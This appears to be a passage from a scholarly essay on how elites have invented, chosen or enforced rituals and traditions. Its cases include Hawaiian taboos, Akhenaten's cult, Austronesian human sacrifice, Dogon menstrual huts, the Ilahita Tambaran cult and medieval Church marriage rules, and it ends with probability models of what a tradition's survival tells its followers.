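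### Traditions that somebody made up

Historians can name the people who invented some supposedly ancient practices. *The Invention of Tradition* (1983), a book of essays edited by Eric Hobsbawm and Terence Ranger, collects examples. Hobsbawm used the phrase for rituals and symbols that teach values through repetition and claim a largely false continuity with the past. Hugh Trevor-Roper's essay attributes the short kilt of the Scottish Highlands to Thomas Rawlinson, an English ironmaster of the early eighteenth century, and says he wanted a garment his workers could move in more easily than a belted blanket. Cloth manufacturers later did much to establish a separate tartan for each clan. Rawlinson and the manufacturers had reasons to promote these clothes, but they were not trying to rule the Highlanders.

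Ranger's essay deals with colonial Africa. British officials wanted to govern through custom, so they asked chiefs and older men what the custom was and wrote down the answers. People had previously argued about custom and adjusted it from case to case, but it was much harder to change once it was written down and a court enforced it. The older men could describe as ancient whatever gave them more control over young people and women. Martin Chanock found something similar in his 1985 history of law in what are now Malawi and Zambia. Chiefs and elders complained that women were out of control, and colonial courts helped turn their complaints into customary law.

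In these courts, the elders created some rules and chose others, and officials enforced the result. The evidence of intent is fairly good, since both sides discussed what they wanted. But "invention" makes it sound as though they could make up anything, when the elders' version of custom succeeded partly because much of it was true. In 1993 Ranger himself came to prefer the word "imagination", because Africans had gone on reworking the traditions that colonial rule offered them. Thomas Spear argued in 2003 that chiefs and officials had to work with ideas that people already recognized, since a chief whose customs nobody accepted was of little use as a ruler.

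A false claim that a rule is ancient matters more to the people who follow it than the rule's actual age. A woman who hears that her people have always followed a rule may assume that many generations have tested it. If her grandfather's friends dictated it to a clerk, many generations have not tested it, and she has no easy way to find that out.

### The end of the Hawaiian taboos

If an elite can deliberately maintain a ritual system, it should also be able to end one. Hawaii's rulers ended the *kapu*, or taboo, system in 1819, which Singh and colleagues include among their examples of powerful people deliberately making or ending rules. Under this system, men and women could not eat together, and women could not eat pork, coconuts or most kinds of banana. Other taboos protected chiefs and their property. Offenders could be put to death.

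Kamehameha I, who had united the Hawaiian Islands by conquest, died in May 1819. Two of his widows then pressed his son and successor, Liholiho, to give up the eating taboos. They were Keōpūolani, who was Liholiho's mother and held the highest rank in the kingdom, and Kaʻahumanu, who now shared in the government. Liholiho hesitated for months. In November, at a feast before chiefs and foreign guests, he sat down at the women's table and ate. He then ordered temples and images destroyed, and the high priest, Hewahewa, supported him. American missionaries did not arrive until the following year.

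The women stood to gain from the change, because the taboos limited the authority of even the highest-born women. Other motives are harder to prove. Foreign sailors had broken the taboos for forty years without any visible punishment, and some Hawaiian women had eaten forbidden food aboard the ships. A dynasty with muskets may also have needed the priests less than earlier chiefs had. Abolition also weakened a rival, Liholiho's cousin Kekuaokalani, whose prestige came mainly from his role as guardian of the war god, which the old king had given him. But it gave him a reason to rebel as well. He took up arms for the old religion, and the royal army killed him in December.

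The case is an unusually clear example of how much a public system can depend on its enforcers. A few people at the top withdrew their support, and within months the state temples were out of use. But household worship survived in many places, and people continued to make offerings to Pele, the volcano goddess. Families could keep up that part of the religion without a king. Most written accounts come from missionaries or from Hawaiians educated at mission schools, and both groups had reason to describe the change as a clean break that prepared the islands for Christianity.

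### Cults that failed

Creating a ritual seems to have been harder than ending one. The classic case is Akhenaten, who ruled Egypt in the fourteenth century BC. He raised the Aten, the sun disc, above all other gods, built a new capital for it, and sent men to chisel the name of the god Amun out of monuments across the country. The new cult's hymns and images made the king and his family the Aten's intermediaries, so he clearly stood to gain from it. He was an unusually complete designer, because he created the cult, chose it over its rivals and enforced it.

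After Akhenaten's death, the court went back to the old gods within a few years. Tutankhamun announced that he was restoring neglected temples, and later kings pulled Akhenaten's buildings apart for their stone. Even in Akhenaten's own capital, excavators have found small figures and amulets of household gods such as Bes and Taweret, who protected women in childbirth. Akhenaten had the power to close temples, but he offered women in labour nothing that would make them give up these gods.

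In May 1794 Maximilien Robespierre persuaded the National Convention, the assembly that ruled revolutionary France, to recognize a Supreme Being and the immortality of the soul. He thought a republic needed such beliefs to keep citizens virtuous, which is close to what Polybius had said of Rome. The painter Jacques-Louis David designed the main festival, held in Paris on 8 June, with an artificial mountain and a procession led by Robespierre. Some of his colleagues muttered that he was acting like a pope. They had him guillotined on 28 July, and the cult ended soon afterward.

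Catholics meanwhile kept their own religion going with few resources. Suzanne Desan, a historian of the Revolution, describes villages in Burgundy where a schoolmaster or another layman led the prayers of the mass after the priest had gone. They had learned the words as children, so they did not need the state to supply them.

Some designed cults succeeded. The first Ptolemies, the Macedonian kings who ruled Egypt after Alexander the Great, promoted the god Serapis and gave him a Greek appearance and a great temple at Alexandria. They based him on Osiris-Apis, whom Egyptians already worshipped at Memphis, and did not ask anyone to give up Isis or Zeus. His cult spread around the Mediterranean and outlived the dynasty by centuries. Akhenaten and Robespierre, by contrast, both tried to replace existing worship with something new, although neither held power long enough for anyone to know what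 two or three generations of enforcement might have done.

### Whose hand the records preserve

In most of these cases, rulers controlled the public and official part of a ritual. They could decide whose reading of an oracle was final, which temple got money and whether a vote went ahead. They had much less control over what families did at home, where nobody was watching and a rule would have needed constant enforcement. Zande princes, for example, could settle lawsuits with their oracles but could not attend every consultation in the bush.

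The surviving evidence is biased towards rulers. Shang divination looks like a royal practice largely because the court carved its results into bone. Farmers who burned a sheep's shoulder blade without writing on it would have left almost no written record. We know about Roman augury mostly from senators, Tianhou's rise partly from lists of imperial titles, and African custom from the files of colonial courts. Such documents record what officials ordered or wished to have achieved. At Amarna, Akhenaten's capital, the royal monuments suggest a country devoted to the Aten, but rubbish from ordinary houses contradicts this.

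The record can also be biased in the opposite direction, because a designer who succeeds completely may be forgotten once his followers come to think that the practice has always existed. Historians know about Robespierre's cult because it was new and it collapsed, and about the bribe at Delphi because Cobon was caught. An ancient priest who quietly dropped an inconvenient prayer would have left no trace. So the lack of a known designer is weak evidence that there was none, especially where a rite includes tribute to someone or determines who is in charge.

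The first bias is probably larger. Rulers had strong reasons to advertise their control over the gods, and wherever there is independent evidence from households or villages, that control looks weaker than it does in official accounts. But even weak control was enough to decide lawsuits, elections and taxes.

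## Who gained from the norms

Finding out who gained from a norm takes different evidence from finding out who was in charge, because a ruler can control a ritual without gaining much from it, and people can gain from a rule that nobody made for their benefit. Some researchers compare dozens of societies to see whether a practice is associated with inequality. Others spend years in one village, where they can ask who loses from a custom, who gains, who knows its effects and whether anybody planned it.

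### Human sacrifice and rank

Human sacrifice did not benefit its victims, but according to the social control hypothesis it helped rulers by making their authority look legitimate, which kept a class system in place. The evidence for this was mostly anecdotal until Joseph Watts and colleagues tested it on 93 cultures in *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies* (2016). All 93 belong to the Austronesian language family, which spread from Taiwan across the Pacific to Easter Island and west to Madagascar.

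*Pulotu* (Watts, Sheehan and colleagues, 2015) describes the database behind this work. Coders read ethnographies and explorers' reports, an average of 20 sources per culture, and recorded what each culture was like before a world religion changed it. They left out Bali and Java, where Hinduism and Islam had arrived too early for anyone to describe the older religion.

Watts's team sorted the cultures by how much people inherited wealth and status, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did human sacrifice create social stratification?* Popular Science's *Human Sacrifice May Have Helped Create Complex Societies* gives the counts for the most and least equal groups. The middle row is calculated from the total of 93 cultures and the published rate of 37 per cent.

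| Type of society | Inherited wealth and status | Cultures | Practised human sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | None | 20 | 5 (25%) |
| Moderately stratified | Yes, but a person could rise or fall | 46 | 17 (37%) |
| Highly stratified | Yes, with little change within a generation | 27 | 18 (67%) |

These percentages prove little by themselves because cultures that share ancestors are not independent cases, a problem that also affects Goldman's comparison of Polynesian societies. They also don't establish whether sacrifice came before or after steep inequality. Watts and colleagues dealt with both problems by using a family tree of languages.

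Linguists build such a tree from basic vocabulary, such as the words for "hand" and "bird", which people usually inherit and seldom borrow. Languages that share more of these words generally separated more recently. Researchers then place each culture at the tip of its language's branch and mark whether it had sacrifice and whether it had inherited ranks, which gives four possible combinations. A computer program estimates the rates of change between these combinations that best explain the pattern at the tips. If the model fits the data much better when each trait can affect the other's rate of change, the two probably evolved together. Researchers usually repeat the calculation over many plausible trees, because nobody knows the exact one.

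An invented example shows what "stabilizing" means here. Suppose a ranked society without sacrifice has a 30 per cent chance of becoming egalitarian in any thousand years, and a ranked society with sacrifice has a 10 per cent chance. After three thousand years, 73 per cent of the sacrificing societies would have kept their ranks throughout, but only 34 per cent of the others. Researchers work backwards, estimating the chances from which branches of the tree still have ranks. They can infer whether sacrifice or high inequality came first in the same way, by comparing how often sacrificing societies became more unequal with how often very unequal societies took up sacrifice.

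Watts and colleagues found strong support for the claims that sacrifice made inherited ranks more durable and made a society more likely to move to a strictly inherited class system. They did not find that sacrifice created inequality in egalitarian societies, and such a finding would be hard to reconcile with the five egalitarian cultures that practised it.

The victims of human sacrifice were usually slaves, captives or other people of low status, and the instigators were usually priests and chiefs. Occasions included a chief's funeral, a new building or a broken taboo. Watts suggests that elites co-opted the ritual as a means of control, and that blaming the gods for a death made revenge on the killers less likely. On this account, elites chose and enforced the practice but did not necessarily invent it. Although people knew who had ordered a killing, we can't now tell how many of the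 chiefs believed that a god had asked for it.

A chief also could not have planned the effect that Watts measured. He might have wanted to frighten his subjects at his father's funeral, but he could hardly have wanted to make hereditary rank more durable over the next thousand years. If the hypothesis is right, chiefs may well have intended the short-term benefit and produced the long-term one by accident.

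### Doubts about the sacrifice study

Jan Bremmer, a historian who edited a book on human sacrifice, told The Christian Science Monitor that he accepts the correlation between sacrifice and inequality but is less sure about the cause. Unequal societies also tend to be larger, and a small community will not readily kill people it needs, so size might explain part of the pattern. He also objects that the study recorded only whether a culture had sacrifice, so a culture that killed one captive in living memory counts the same as one that killed people at every temple festival.

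The anthropologist Michael Winkelman suspects that Watts and colleagues measured socially approved killing in general, according to Scientific American's *How Human Sacrifice Propped Up the Social Order*. In some of the cultures, people were killed for breaking taboos, which makes the killings hard to tell apart from executions. If Winkelman is right, the finding is about violent punishment, and religion may have mattered less than the paper's title suggests.

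Rulers were not the only people who gained. Scientific American mentions Li Bing, a Chinese administrator who stopped the sacrifice of young women to a river god in Sichuan in the third century BC. Some writers think he had exposed a local racket in which ordinary families got rid of unwanted daughters and collected compensation.

Peter Turchin, who uses statistics to study the rise and fall of states, made a broader objection, which Safranski quotes in *Turchin on Human Sacrifice and Society*. He complains that Watts and colleagues did not test their hypothesis against a rival, and he offers one. In his view, war forced societies to become large and to accept commanders, who then abused their power and made themselves god-kings. He sees sacrifice as a side effect of this, and a harmful one, because extreme inequality destroys cooperation between rulers and ruled and leaves a state open to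 rebellion and conquest.

The two hypotheses make different predictions about what happens as societies grow. If sacrifice stabilizes unequal societies, it should persist as they grow from thousands of people to millions. Turchin points out that the Austronesian sample cannot test this. Hawaii was its most complex society, and a Hawaiian chiefdom had tens of thousands of people, at most about 100,000, whereas the largest empires of Europe, Asia and Africa had tens of millions. Researchers at Seshat, the historical databank Turchin helped found, have since argued that sacrifice destabilizes very large societies.

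Big empires mostly gave up human sacrifice, which is consistent with this argument but doesn't establish it. An empire with tax collectors, courts and a standing army may have had less use for the practice, or it may have adopted a religion that forbade it. Safranski also raises cases that fit the argument poorly. The Aztec empire had at least five million people by low estimates and was still sacrificing captives when the Spanish arrived. Rome outlawed the practice only in the last century of the Republic, when it already dominated the Mediterranean. He concedes that the Aztecs' wish to take prisoners alive hampered them against the Spanish.

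Watts and Turchin disagree less than they seem to about who gained from human sacrifice. Turchin grants that it may have helped god-kings and nobles keep the lower classes subordinate, but he denies that it made their societies last longer. Both could be right if sacrifice protected rulers from their subjects but also weakened their states against neighbours.

A more technical doubt concerns the tree, because words and customs can have different histories. *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* (Evans, Greenhill and colleagues, 2021), which Watts co-authored, reviews the pitfalls. Canadian football, for example, descends from rugby, but it appears beside American football on a family tree of football codes because the two borrowed so much from each other. Belief in moralizing high gods seems to have reached some Austronesian peoples through Muslim traders rather than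 their ancestors. Chiefs could likewise have copied sacrifice from neighbouring chiefs, perhaps along with other marks of rank.

Borrowing of this kind is hard to detect because neighbours are often close relatives who live in similar places. *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples* describes types of social organization that each dominate in particular regions, a pattern that could come from shared descent, contact or both. Evans and colleagues recommend checking reconstructions against archaeology. This has worked for political complexity in the Pacific, where the tree and the excavated villages both indicate small local communities at an early stage. Sacrifice is harder to check because a skeleton may show a violent death but not the reason for it.

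The study is still better evidence than a list of anecdotes. Its results make it fairly likely that sacrifice and inherited rank supported each other in Austronesian societies, but the claim that sacrifice was usually the cause deserves less confidence.

### Chiefs and priests rising together

Six years later, several of the same researchers studied political and religious authority in 97 Austronesian societies (Sheehan, Watts and colleagues, 2022, *Coevolution of religious and political authority in Austronesian societies*). They defined political authority as a recognized right to manage dealings between living people, and religious authority as a right to manage dealings between people and supernatural powers. They coded each as absent above the household, or as extending to part of a community, a whole community or several communities.

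Sheehan and colleagues used a newer method that treats each kind of authority as a matter of degree, whereas earlier methods could handle only traits that were present or absent. It also adjusts for how far apart the societies are. They estimated a 97 per cent probability that more political authority led to more religious authority, and a 94 per cent probability of the reverse. Neither effect was clearly stronger, so they found no sign that either chiefs or priests usually came first.

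They also found that lopsided arrangements were unstable. Where chiefs had wide authority and priests had little, the model predicts that religious authority will grow and political authority will shrink. It predicts the reverse where priests had far more authority than chiefs.

Elite manipulation easily explains why chiefs and priests would support each other. A chief wants obedience, so he sponsors priests who say that the gods chose him. The priests want land and protection from rivals, so they support a strong chief. One ethnographer reports that on the island of Chuuk, "political priests" gave chiefs divine approval and the spirit power that went with it. Without such support, ambitious leaders would presumably have struggled, and the chief's authority would have shrunk.

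But a common cause would produce the same pattern. If a population grows and its villages begin to share irrigation or defence, they may need someone to settle disputes between them and someone to lead rituals for all of them. Both kinds of authority would then expand because the community had grown, even if chief and priest never helped each other. If one lagged behind, the gap would tend to close. Sheehan and colleagues suggest another common cause, a general acceptance of authority, since people who already obey one officeholder may find it easier to obey a second. A researcher who knows only how much authority each society had cannot distinguish between these explanations.

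The coding is also coarse. Sheehan and colleagues gave the Toba Batak of Sumatra the highest score for both political and religious authority. But the most powerful Batak chiefs governed perhaps a thousand people, while tens of thousands or more accepted the religious authority of a priest-king. A finer scale might have shown that one kind of authority tended to develop before the other.

The researchers also tested whether the two offices tended to separate or merge over time, and neither trend fitted best. In Hawaii one divine king held both. In Tonga a sacred ruler, the Tu'i Tonga, outranked political rulers who had more power than him. Tikopia had four chiefs of equal political standing, one of whom ranked first in the island's ceremonies. An elite could evidently benefit from religion under several arrangements, which makes a single common plan less likely.

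None of the figures measures benefit. A leader with wide authority could be a chief who takes the best land or a priest who organizes a fair distribution of water. Finding out who benefits requires looking at how a particular rule affects particular people.

### The menstrual huts of the Dogon

Among the Dogon of Mali, women who follow the indigenous religion sleep in a special hut while menstruating. The anthropologist Beverly Strassmann, who studied the practice, argues that this rule makes it harder for a wife to pass off another man's child as her husband's.

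The argument depends on how seldom Dogon women menstruate. They use no contraception and have 8.6 live births on average, according to *Menstrual cycling and breast cancer* (1999), so a woman spends much of her fertile life pregnant or breastfeeding. When she returns to the menstrual hut after weaning a child, everyone can see that she is not pregnant, and when her visits stop, they can infer that she probably is. If her husband was away between her last visit and the first one she missed, he and his relatives have a reason to ask whether the child is his. Without the hut, she could be vague about when she conceived.

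A signal like this is useful only if women don't fake it. A woman who was already pregnant by a lover could go to the hut anyway, then sleep with her husband and let him believe the child was his. Strassmann recorded visits to the huts over 736 days in a village of 460 people (the population given in her thesis, *The reproductive ecology of the Dogon of Mali*). To find out when women were really menstruating, she also collected urine from 93 women twice a week for ten weeks and measured the hormones that rise and fall over a cycle. The hormone profiles indicated that women generally went to the hut when they were menstruating and not at other times.

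*Religion as a means to assure paternity* (Strassmann, Kurapati and colleagues, 2012) later tested this genetically by comparing the DNA of fathers and sons. Where the mother used the hut, 1.3 per cent of the sons were not the biological sons of their supposed fathers, compared with 2.9 per cent where she did not. If using the hut made no difference, a gap at least this large in the direction the researchers expected would appear by chance about once in fifty times. With about 1,700 pairs and rates this low, the result rests on a few dozen mismatches at most.

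According to *How religion promotes confidence about paternity* (2012), a University of Michigan press release, the same families and villages include Muslims, two kinds of Christians and followers of the indigenous religion. This is a strength of the design because differences in wealth or climate are unlikely to explain the result. But families chose their religion, and those who stayed with the indigenous religion may have been stricter in other ways.

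The results by religion also complicate the case for the hut itself. The Society for Menstrual Cycle Research's *Menstrual huts, metaforms, movies, and more weekend links* (2012) covers the study, in which the odds of a mismatch were about five times higher among Christians than in the indigenous group, but no higher among Muslims. If Muslim husbands can be as confident as their indigenous neighbours without the huts, then other ways of supervising wives work about as well.

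The menstrual taboo burdens women, who must sleep away from home for several nights, cannot cook for others, and cannot keep their cycles private. Some may enjoy the rest from work, though that would not make the rule voluntary. Husbands and their male-line relatives gain because they are less likely to raise another man's son and leave him land. Strassmann reports that husbands impose the taboo on their wives, and that the huts stand close to the men's shelter, from which men can watch who comes and goes. A mother and her children may also gain if a husband who is confident the children are his provides for them better, but she could get that benefit without a hut if he trusted her.

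Many Dogon seem to understand what the rule does, and Strassmann's informants told her that it helped husbands and their lineages avoid being deceived. The official reason is that menstrual blood is dangerous to men. In *Becoming Human in Dogon, Mali*, van Beek describes men who believe that contact with it could make them lose their virility and their right to perform sacrifices. Old men replaster the huts because they have less virility to lose. Men who had merely invented the danger to control women would not need this arrangement. The fear appears to be real, although it also saves husbands much of the trouble of enforcing the rule.

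Dogon men told Van Beek that a woman is fertile during the five-day week after her seclusion, and they credit a child to the first man she sleeps with after menstruating. But in a typical cycle, ovulation falls around the fourteenth day, several days after that week ends. The first man may often not be the father, which makes the customs look less like an efficient way to establish paternity. If men designed these customs to identify fathers, they did so with a poor idea of when women conceive, as one would expect from causal opacity.

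It is also unlikely that the huts spread because men who used them left more biological sons. A boy learns his religion from the man who brings him up, even if his biological father is a neighbour. A simpler explanation is that each generation of husbands enforces the rule because it serves their interests. Dogon elders need not have invented the idea, since menstrual taboos occur in many unconnected societies. Unlike the Fijian fish taboos, this rule burdens a different group from the one that enforces it.

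### A secret that the men kept

In the Dogon case, the purpose was fairly open. Donald Tuzin, an American anthropologist, described a much more deliberate deception in Ilahita, an Arapesh village in the Sepik region of New Guinea. His main accounts are *The Voice of the Tambaran* (1980) and *The Cassowary's Revenge* (1997).

The Tambaran was a men's cult named after the spirits at its centre. When men held its ceremonies, women and children heard terrible voices from inside the spirit house. The men said the spirits had come and were hungry, and women supplied pork and yams. In fact the men made the voices with pipes and other instruments, and ate the food themselves. Boys learned the secret in stages through painful initiations. Women who found out could expect to be killed.

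The men gained meat, prestige and obedience. Women did much of the work of raising the pigs and lived with the threat of violence. Boys also suffered, but they could expect to benefit later, as could young men under elders' food taboos.

Every initiated man knew that the voices were a trick, so the cult is the closest case in this survey to the shrewd inventor of the gods in the Athenian play. But the men also believed that the Tambaran was a real power on which their yams and their success in war depended, and that the deception was part of serving it, so Tuzin did not think they were simply frauds. Some were uneasy about lying to their wives and about the cruelty of the rites. It is harder to say what the women knew, because admitting any suspicions was dangerous.

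The men of Ilahita maintained the deception, but their ancestors had adopted the cult in the nineteenth century from the Abelam, a more powerful people who were expanding into the area. Tuzin connects the cult with the size of the village, which had about 1,500 people when he lived there. Villages in the region usually split long before they grew that large. The cult divided the men into paired groups that had to initiate each other's sons and compete with each other at growing yams. These ties cut across the clans, so a quarrel between two clans was less likely to break up the village.

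Henrich uses Ilahita as an example of cultural group selection. In his account, elders copied the cult of a successful enemy but made mistakes in fitting it to their own clans, and some of the mistakes happened to unite the village more closely. If he is right, the elders chose the cult on purpose, but some of its best effects were accidental. Women may also have gained from living in a village that its enemies could not easily destroy. But that does not justify the particular terms they got, because the paired groups could have held the village together without anyone pretending that spirits ate the pork.

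The cult's own members ended it in 1984, when men stood up in church during a Christian revival and told the women that the Tambaran had been a lie. Tuzin returned the following year and found that men had lost much of their authority and that relations between husbands and wives had become more hostile in many homes. This is some evidence that the secret had mattered. If the women had always known and had been playing along, the confession should have changed less, although a public admission can matter even when it tells people nothing new.

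The men gave up a secret that benefited them, without any visible pressure from the women. This is hard to explain if people maintain whatever rules benefit them. Tuzin thinks guilt played a part, along with hopes raised by the new religion. Many of the men no longer believed in what they were doing, and an elite may need that belief to stay together.

### The Church and the marriage of cousins

Women in Ilahita could not read a written account of the cult's purpose. Many medieval European writings about marriage rules survive, but historians still disagree about who planned what.

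From the fourth century, bishops, councils and Christian emperors narrowed whom a Christian could marry. They banned marriage between first cousins and between a widow and her dead husband's brother, then gradually extended the bans to more distant relatives, reaching sixth cousins by the eleventh century, at least on paper. The Church also discouraged divorce, concubinage, the remarriage of widows and the adoption of heirs.

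The anthropologist Jack Goody argued in *The Development of the Family and Marriage in Europe* (1983) that each of these rules removed a way of keeping property in the family. He estimated that in a population of roughly constant size, about a fifth of couples would have no surviving children and another fifth would have only daughters. A man without a son could once have adopted a nephew or taken a second wife, and a man with only a daughter could have married her to a cousin so that the land stayed with his kin. If the Church prevented this, more people would die without a close heir, and they might well leave their land to the Church.

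Small gifts could add up, because the Church outlasted its donors and seldom gave land back. If a tenth of families in each generation had no heir and left a quarter of their land to the Church, it would gain 2.5 per cent of the land still in private hands each generation. After ten generations, or about 250 years, it would own about 22 per cent of all the land. Goody cites estimates that the Church held around a third of the productive land in what is now France by the end of the seventh century. This calculation leaves out gifts from kings, which were large, and confiscations by kings, which could also be large.

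At least one churchman saw the connection between heirs and bequests. Salvian, a fifth-century priest in Marseille, urged Christians to leave their wealth to the Church for the good of their souls, and he attacked childless people who adopted heirs instead. This is evidence of motive in matters of adoption and inheritance, but it doesn't show that the bishops who banned marriage between cousins did so to gain land.

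Other facts fit Goody's argument less well. The Church condemned abortion and infanticide, and both prohibitions would tend to increase the number of heirs. The widest bans on marriage between relatives came long after the Church had acquired a great deal of land. A ban on marrying cousins does not reduce the number of children a couple has. It can move land from one family to another, but the Church benefits only if somebody then gives it the land. Some early churchmen gave a different reason for the bans, that the children of close relatives did not thrive, which they may have drawn partly from observation and partly from scripture.

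In *The WEIRDest People in the World* (2020), Henrich argues that the same rules slowly broke up the clans of western Europe. People who could not marry within a large kin group, or rely on one, formed guilds, towns, monasteries and universities with non-relatives. He thinks that over the centuries they became more individualistic and more willing to trust strangers. He and his colleagues find that populations whose ancestors spent longer under the western Church tend to score higher on measures of these traits today. Within Italy, provinces where fewer people married cousins in the twentieth century also had more voluntary blood donors. These are correlations, and something else, such as trade or early city government, could have both weakened clans and encouraged trust.

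Henrich is surely right that no sixth-century pope was trying to produce universities, and Goody need not disagree. Henrich in turn accepts that the rules made the Church rich. Goody is mostly explaining why the Church adopted and kept the rules, while Henrich is mostly explaining what followed from them a thousand years later, though their quarrel is often described as one between design and accident.

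The rules had authors, since Church councils debated them and wrote them down, and the rules benefited the Church. But Elster's objection applies here too, because the fact that the Church gained land does not prove that it made the rules for that purpose.

Competition could supply the missing mechanism without anyone planning it. Henrich describes several religious groups in late antiquity with different rules about marriage. Even if the bishops of each were entirely sincere, a church whose rules happened to bring in land could build more monasteries and send out more missionaries than its rivals, and its rules would spread with it. The Church's gain would then help to explain why its rules lasted, although nobody had adopted them for that gain. An observer who found a rich church with convenient marriage rules centuries later might wrongly suspect a plan.

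The clergy's interest in the rules probably changed over time. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council narrowed the marriage ban from sixth cousins to third cousins, which a Church interested only in profit would have had little reason to do. But by the later Middle Ages, noble families often paid fees for dispensations to marry relatives still covered by the ban. A pope could then see that the rule raised money, whatever the bishops who first banned such marriages had intended.

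## What a tradition's survival tells its followers

The medieval ban on marriage between cousins helped make the Church rich, but that does not make it a bad rule. Whatever the bishops' motives, the children of first cousins have a somewhat higher risk of inherited disease. Rejecting a belief or practice merely because of its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy ("genetic" here refers to origin, not genes). For example, the German chemist August Kekulé said he arrived at the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. Chemists accept the structure because of later experiments, even though the dream was no evidence for it.

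People can also make this mistake in a tradition's favour, by assuming that a custom must be wise because no one planned it. In either case, inferring a custom's worth from its origin requires a further reason to think that practices with that origin tend to be good or bad.

A tradition's origin matters to people who have no other evidence of whether it works. A priest might sell water from the temple well and teach that the gods punish anyone who eats with unwashed hands. A modern doctor can ignore his motive because she knows what washing does to germs. A villager who has never heard of germs washes because everyone always has, and he assumes that such an old custom must do some good. If he then learns that the priest sells the water, he should be less sure of this. Washing is as healthy as before, but the water sales also explain why the custom lasted, so its age is no longer much evidence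 that it is healthy.

Most followers of a tradition, like the villager, cannot see how it produces its effects (causal opacity), so its survival is often the best evidence they have. Whether a ruler or priest shaped the tradition affects what they can infer from its survival, and a calculation with invented numbers can show roughly how much.

### How much survival is worth

Suppose that half of all practices are good for the people who follow them and half are bad. Suppose also that, where no ruler interferes, a good practice survives with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2. Out of 100 of each, 80 good ones and 20 bad ones remain, so learning that a practice has survived raises the probability followers can give to its being good from 0.5 to 0.8.

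Now suppose that rulers decide which practices survive, and that what suits them is unrelated to what suits their subjects. Good and bad practices both survive with probability 0.6, so 60 of each remain from an initial 100 of each. A surviving practice is good with probability 0.5, the same as before, so followers learn nothing from its survival about whether it is good.

Followers usually don't know whether rulers controlled a given practice. If they put the chance at 30 per cent, a good practice survives with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74, and a bad one with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32. A surviving practice is then good with probability 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.32), or about 0.70.

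| Chance that rulers control the practice | Good practices surviving, out of 100 | Bad practices surviving, out of 100 | Probability that a survivor is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 74 | 32 | 0.70 |
| Certain | 60 | 60 | 0.50 |

A moderate suspicion that rulers control a tradition therefore weakens the evidence from its survival but leaves much of it. However, nobody has measured these probabilities for real traditions, and 0.8 against 0.2 is generous, because free copying also preserves many useless healing rituals.

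The 30 per cent chance of elite control should also vary with the kind of practice, since some are easier for elites to shape. If the chance is 90 per cent for a rule about tribute, the rule's survival raises the probability that it is good from 0.5 to only about 0.53. For a cooking method, where the chance of control might be 5 per cent, survival raises that probability to 0.78. So a farmer could sensibly follow her grandmother's recipe for manioc while doubting what her grandmother told her about the chief's share of the harvest.

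Rulers may also prefer practices that harm their subjects, perhaps a tax or a duty to work in the mines. If they keep good practices with probability 0.4 and bad ones with probability 0.8, a practice that survives under their control is good only one time in three, so its survival is evidence that it is bad.

A very old tradition has survived many rounds of sorting, but whether that makes it safer depends on whether merit or power preserves practices better. Suppose that rulers protect 30 per cent of practices and that each of these, good or bad, survives each round with probability 0.9. The others survive each round with probability 0.8 if good and 0.2 if bad, as before.

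| Rounds survived | Probability that a survivor is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.55 |

At first, the longer a practice has survived, the more likely it is to be good, because bad practices that nobody protects soon die out. But unprotected good practices also disappear gradually, and after 20 rounds about 90 per cent of the survivors are practices that rulers protected. If rulers protected practices with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, the probability that a survivor is good would keep rising with age. Few dynasties last for 20 generations, but a priesthood or a landowning class might.

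What a practice's survival tells its followers depends on who selected it and hardly at all on who invented it. The later survival of the cult of Serapis, for instance, owed little to the Ptolemies who had promoted it, and Azande went on consulting the poison oracle without any support from the courts. Followers can better judge whether a practice has merit by looking at what happened where nobody enforced it. Even then, they mostly learn that people liked it, which in the case of Serapis doesn't show that he answered prayers.

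### An inquiry designed to convict

The calculation treats a practice as either good or bad. But people consult many rituals for advice, and a ritual's designer can make that advice partly reliable. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much a designer can gain this way, even when he never lies and everyone knows what he wants.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge thinks convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so without evidence she acquits everybody. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. By law he must then report the full result.

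A perfect investigation would lead the judge to convict only the 30 per cent of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions by designing a less accurate one. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates all 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. The judge knows that an implicated defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so she has no reason to prefer acquittal, and the model assumes that in a tie she does what the prosecutor wants. If the investigation cleared one more innocent person, she would have a reason to prefer conviction.

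| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect | 30 | 100 |
| Designed by the prosecutor | 60 | 70 |

The judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants although she knows that 70 per cent are innocent. She is right in 70 per cent of cases, as often as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing evidence. The inquiry provides information, but only the prosecutor benefits from it.

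A priest could design a ritual test to serve his own interests. Suppose a late frost comes in 30 springs out of 100. Villagers who plant early lose their seedlings if there is a frost, and villagers who wait lose an equally valuable part of the growing season if there isn't. Without advice, they would plant early every year and be right in 70 springs. The priest presides over a festival whenever they wait, so he wants them to wait often. He teaches that the gods warn of frost through the call of a certain bird, and he has picked one that calls before every late frost but also in 30 of the 70 mild springs.

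Anyone can hear the bird, so the priest cannot lie about it. The villagers wait in 60 springs, plant early in 40 and make the right choice in 70, which is no better than before. Yet the omen will look impressive, because early planting succeeds every time the bird is silent. The omen also never misses a frost, so villagers who judged it only by missed frosts would call it infallible.

Real followers are usually worse off than the judge, because she knows how the prosecutor designed his inquiry. If the villagers wrongly believed that the bird called only before a frost, the priest could choose a bird that called every spring. They would wait every year and be right in only 30 springs. They might eventually notice the false alarms, since a mild spring is easy to recognize. False alarms would be much harder to notice if the villagers responded to the call with a sacrifice to prevent the frost,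 because the priest could credit every mild spring to the sacrifice.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor reports honestly, but a priest may not do so. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank's report is official with some probability, and otherwise the country's leader chooses its contents. A firm deciding how much to invest cannot tell which kind of report it has received.

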